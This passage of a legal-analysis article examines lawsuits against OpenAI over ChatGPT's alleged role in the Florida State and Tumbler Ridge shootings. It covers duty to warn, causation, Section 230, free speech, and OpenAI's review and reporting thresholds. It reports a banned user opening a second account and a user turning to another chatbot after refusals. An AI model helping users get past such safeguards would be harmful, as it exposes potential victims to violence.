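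Two wounded students, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, filed separate suits in the same court in July. Both suits named Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, according to WTXL's *FSU shooting victims sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT's alleged role*. Reese Gourley, a student from Pennsylvania whom the gunman critically injured, sued on 26 August. WTXL's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* lists eleven OpenAI companies as defendants in that suit. Gourley is seeking punitive damages and compensation for injuries, trauma, medical bills and lost earning capacity. Joshi had asked for punitive damages in May, although a press release described Mall and Askins as the first victims of the shooting to seek them from OpenAI.

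A lawyer for Robert Morales's widow, Betty, said she would sue "very soon", according to MCAC's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*. News outlets don't appear to have reported a filing by early December.

Joshi describes a safer ChatGPT in more detail than the state does in its own lawsuit. Her version would estimate a user's intent instead of only looking for alarming words, keep track of warning signs across conversations, and automatically send worrying cases to a human reviewer. She argues that ChatGPT should have sent Ikner's case to a reviewer no later than when he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university.

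The longer memory would reduce everyone else's privacy, because OpenAI would have to keep more information about all its users. *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* notes that people can switch ChatGPT's memory off. Someone planning an attack could do that to avoid detection, unless OpenAI kept a separate safety record that users couldn't control.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack?

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises OpenAI's motion to dismiss a suit by a woman, probably Joshi. To rule on the motion, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would legally entitle the plaintiff to anything. If OpenAI loses the motion, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal records and question its employees under oath. The judge doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

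OpenAI starts with an advantage because American law generally doesn't require anyone to prevent a stranger's crime, even when a phone call would prevent it. The law makes exceptions for special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patients, and for people whose own conduct created the danger. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk". Joshi similarly alleges that ChatGPT created "a substantial zone of danger".

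OpenAI's lawyers therefore want the judge to see the company as a bystander that didn't call the police, while Joshi's lawyers present it as a manufacturer whose product helped with the planning. The manufacturer argument is better for the plaintiffs, because a manufacturer has to design its product with reasonable care whether or not it has a duty to call the police.

OpenAI foresaw that somebody might use ChatGPT to plan a crime, since it published a warning about that in 2023, but it was much harder to foresee that this particular student would attack that day. Reason argues that his questions needn't have raised alarms, because most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, and someone who fears school shootings might well ask what would happen after one at Florida State. That argument is fair for each question alone, but less convincing when he asked about victims, publicity,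 crowds and a shotgun on the same morning.

Under *McCain*, judges consider the general kind of danger when they decide whether a duty exists, and usually leave the particular events to the jury. So OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known Ikner's plan may not be enough to end the case early. The judge could still rule that a duty to warn about a stranger's crime requires a special relationship, and then OpenAI would probably win on that issue.

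### Would a warning have stopped it?

The plaintiffs also have to prove causation, meaning that the attack would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm, if OpenAI had acted properly. A refusal from ChatGPT might have changed little, because the accused man could have found most of the facts elsewhere. A warning to the police could have done more, but there was very little time.

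At 9:27 a.m., Ikner asked how many victims it takes to get media coverage. The shooting began at 11:57. To stop him in those two and a half hours, software would have had to flag the conversation, an employee would have had to read it and identify him, and the police would have had to find him. According to Joshi, Ikner reached a campus parking garage at about 11 a.m. and stayed in or near his car. Campus police with his name and photograph might have found him there, but only if OpenAI's staff had acted within an hour or so.

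An earlier warning would have given the police more time but less to act on. In March 2025 they would have heard about a student who had asked about Columbine and Virginia Tech. Florida police can ask a judge to take guns away from a dangerous person, but the guns in this case belonged to the student's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. The police could have talked to her, and she might have locked the guns up. A jury could reasonably decide that this would have prevented the attack, or that saying so is only a guess.

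OpenAI can also argue that the gunman's choice to kill broke the link between its conduct and the deaths. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant was careless because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. Joshi says OpenAI was "very well aware" that people might use ChatGPT maliciously.

### Section 230 and free speech

Joshi expected OpenAI to invoke Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for content other people provide, and she addressed that defense in her complaint. She argues that ChatGPT reasons and converses instead of passively storing what others post, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses to train the chatbot.

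Her point about training is weak as she puts it, because other people wrote most of what language models learn from. She would do better to emphasise that ChatGPT composes its answers. Its answer about the busiest hours at the student union may have summarised other websites, but nobody else had written its prediction about news coverage of the shooting Ikner described. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 doesn't protect text that AI generates, though his remark doesn't bind any court.

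A claim that OpenAI failed to warn someone may fall outside Section 230. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court in California let a woman sue the owner of a networking website for models over its failure to warn members about two men. She alleged that the owner knew they were using the site to find women to rape. The judges reasoned that she wasn't suing over anything the website had published. Florida's federal courts don't have to follow that decision, and the facts differ because nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed Ikner.

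According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment, and Joshi replied that it can't shield the company's conduct. The defence has some force, because in 1991 the appeals court that later decided *Internet Brands* refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide whose mistakes had led readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. The judges thought product-liability law covers objects, not the ideas and information in a book. Joshi argues that ChatGPT is a product that people download, not simply "an 'idea' or 'information'".

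The most relevant ruling on chatbots came from another Florida federal court in May 2025. A mother had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* lists wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices among her claims. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue. She wasn't prepared to decide at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

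The company asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Conway denied it in July. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

That decision helps the Florida State plaintiffs, but the judge in Tallahassee doesn't have to follow it, and it concerned a user who died, not people whom a user attacked. OpenAI faces at least one other suit over harm to a third party, which involves a murder-suicide. In March 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss or pause that suit because a California state court was already handling similar cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). That request was not about whether OpenAI owes a duty to strangers.

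### How OpenAI decides whom to report

In August 2025, four months after the shooting, OpenAI published a post, which Askins quotes, on how it handles users who are planning to harm others. When it detects such users, it sends their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The reviewers can ban an account. If they find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". The quoted passage gives no details on how the automatic detection works or how often it is wrong, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the company.

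Askins treats this as evidence that alerting a human reviewer is a design feature OpenAI controls. But a post from August can't show what the system did in April, and the rules OpenAI's reviewers followed on the day of the shooting aren't public. Florida's criminal investigators have demanded those rules and the dates of any changes to them.

The August policy also excluded threats of suicide, because OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Ikner wrote about suicide more often than any other danger, but reviewers would not have reported him for those messages even if they had read them and had been applying that policy in April. They would have needed to see his questions about shootings as well, and to conclude that he was about to attack someone.

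### The warning OpenAI decided not to give

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

In this case OpenAI had noticed the user and banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence, but it decided not to tell the police. She later opened a second account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A ban may stop dangerous people from getting help from ChatGPT, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, and OpenAI then has a harder time seeing what they do next.

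After the attack, Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". OpenAI also said it was making its criteria for contacting the police more flexible because, as Ann O'Leary explained in her February letter, a dangerous user may never mention a target, method or time. The new criteria would make it easier to report someone like Ikner, who never stated a plan in his messages, but only if a reviewer saw those messages.

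Families filed the first seven lawsuits on 29 April in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more suits followed around the start of September, bringing the number of consumer-harm cases against OpenAI to more than 50, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia's government sued in October.

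The most damaging allegation is in the September suits, which claim that staff recommended alerting the police and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs can prove it, the company will struggle to describe the decision as a careful judgment about safety.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these suits too. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) explains that OpenAI filed the request weeks before Monday 7 December, the date some reports give, and that a less redacted version became public that day. In the filing, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

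Those figures are evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked. They also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals to one user gave the company reason to look more closely. Refusals also have limits, since a user can turn to another chatbot. OpenAI says she complained about the newer version and said she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

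On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the quoted conversations secret, but allowed narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons (also covered in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had argued, among other things, that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law for electronic messages, restricted disclosure. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. Even if it does, it lets companies voluntarily give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. So the law probably didn't prevent OpenAI from warning the police, though it didn't require a warning either. Corley's order does not address whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

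### A hundred attackers among a billion users

Reporting every suspicious user would overwhelm the police with reports about innocent people. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automatic detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous.

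Now suppose employees read all the flagged conversations. They report 90% of the attackers they see and clear 99% of the innocent people. They would then report 81 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, or one attacker in every 13 reports. The police could check that many people over a year, especially if the reports were spread across many countries.

Under a stricter rule, reviewers would report fewer innocent people. Suppose they report someone only if their messages include a target, a method and a time. Suppose also that 30% of the flagged attackers but only 0.1% of the innocent people meet this test.

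| Stage | Attackers | Innocent people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Reported after ordinary review | 81 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| Reported under the stricter rule | 27 | about 100 | about 1 in 5 |

The stricter rule protects 900 innocent people from a police inquiry but misses 54 more attackers. O'Leary's explanation suggests that OpenAI moved away from a rule like this after Tumbler Ridge.

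Reviewing one conversation from each of 100,000 users would take about 17,000 hours at ten minutes per conversation, or a year's work for roughly nine full-time employees. OpenAI could easily afford that, so money isn't the main obstacle. But if the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of users every day instead of once a year, the company would need thousands of reviewers.

The larger harm is to privacy. In this example, strangers read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people to find 81 attackers. Many of those people would be novelists, worried students or patients describing violent thoughts they will never act on. Some would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. A visit from armed officers can also be frightening or even dangerous for the 1,000 people OpenAI wrongly reports.

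The real numbers could be much better or worse. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI has chosen a sensible threshold unless it publishes its false-alarm rate and how many of its reports led the police to a genuine threat.

### Is OpenAI like a therapist?

Therapists are the best-known example of professionals who may have to break a confidence to protect someone else. The rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim.

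Many states adopted a version of this rule, often limited to clear threats against an identifiable person. In 1991, a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, but state law now requires mental-health professionals to tell the police about certain specific and imminent threats.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", and it has good reasons. A therapist knows the patient's name, has training in judging danger and can ask what a disturbing remark means. A therapist also sees perhaps a few dozen patients, so mistaken warnings would affect few people, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and no employee reads most of what they write. Ikner's published messages contain no threat against anyone, so even a therapist might have had no legal duty to report them.

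But OpenAI also differs somewhat from an ordinary stranger. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, partly because OpenAI designed it to be warm and to remember them. Once a trained reviewer has read a user's messages and thinks that person may kill someone, the number of other users no longer matters much. The reviewer, like a therapist, then knows something that the possible victims don't.

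A duty to warn that began once an employee had read a user's conversations would cover Tumbler Ridge, where employees read the messages and debated calling the police. It would not cover Florida State unless the plaintiffs discover that someone at OpenAI saw Ikner's conversations in time. It would also give companies a reason not to review conversations, because a company that never did so would never have to warn anyone. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by also requiring a reasonable system of review, but they would then have to decide how many innocent people's conversations a company should read.
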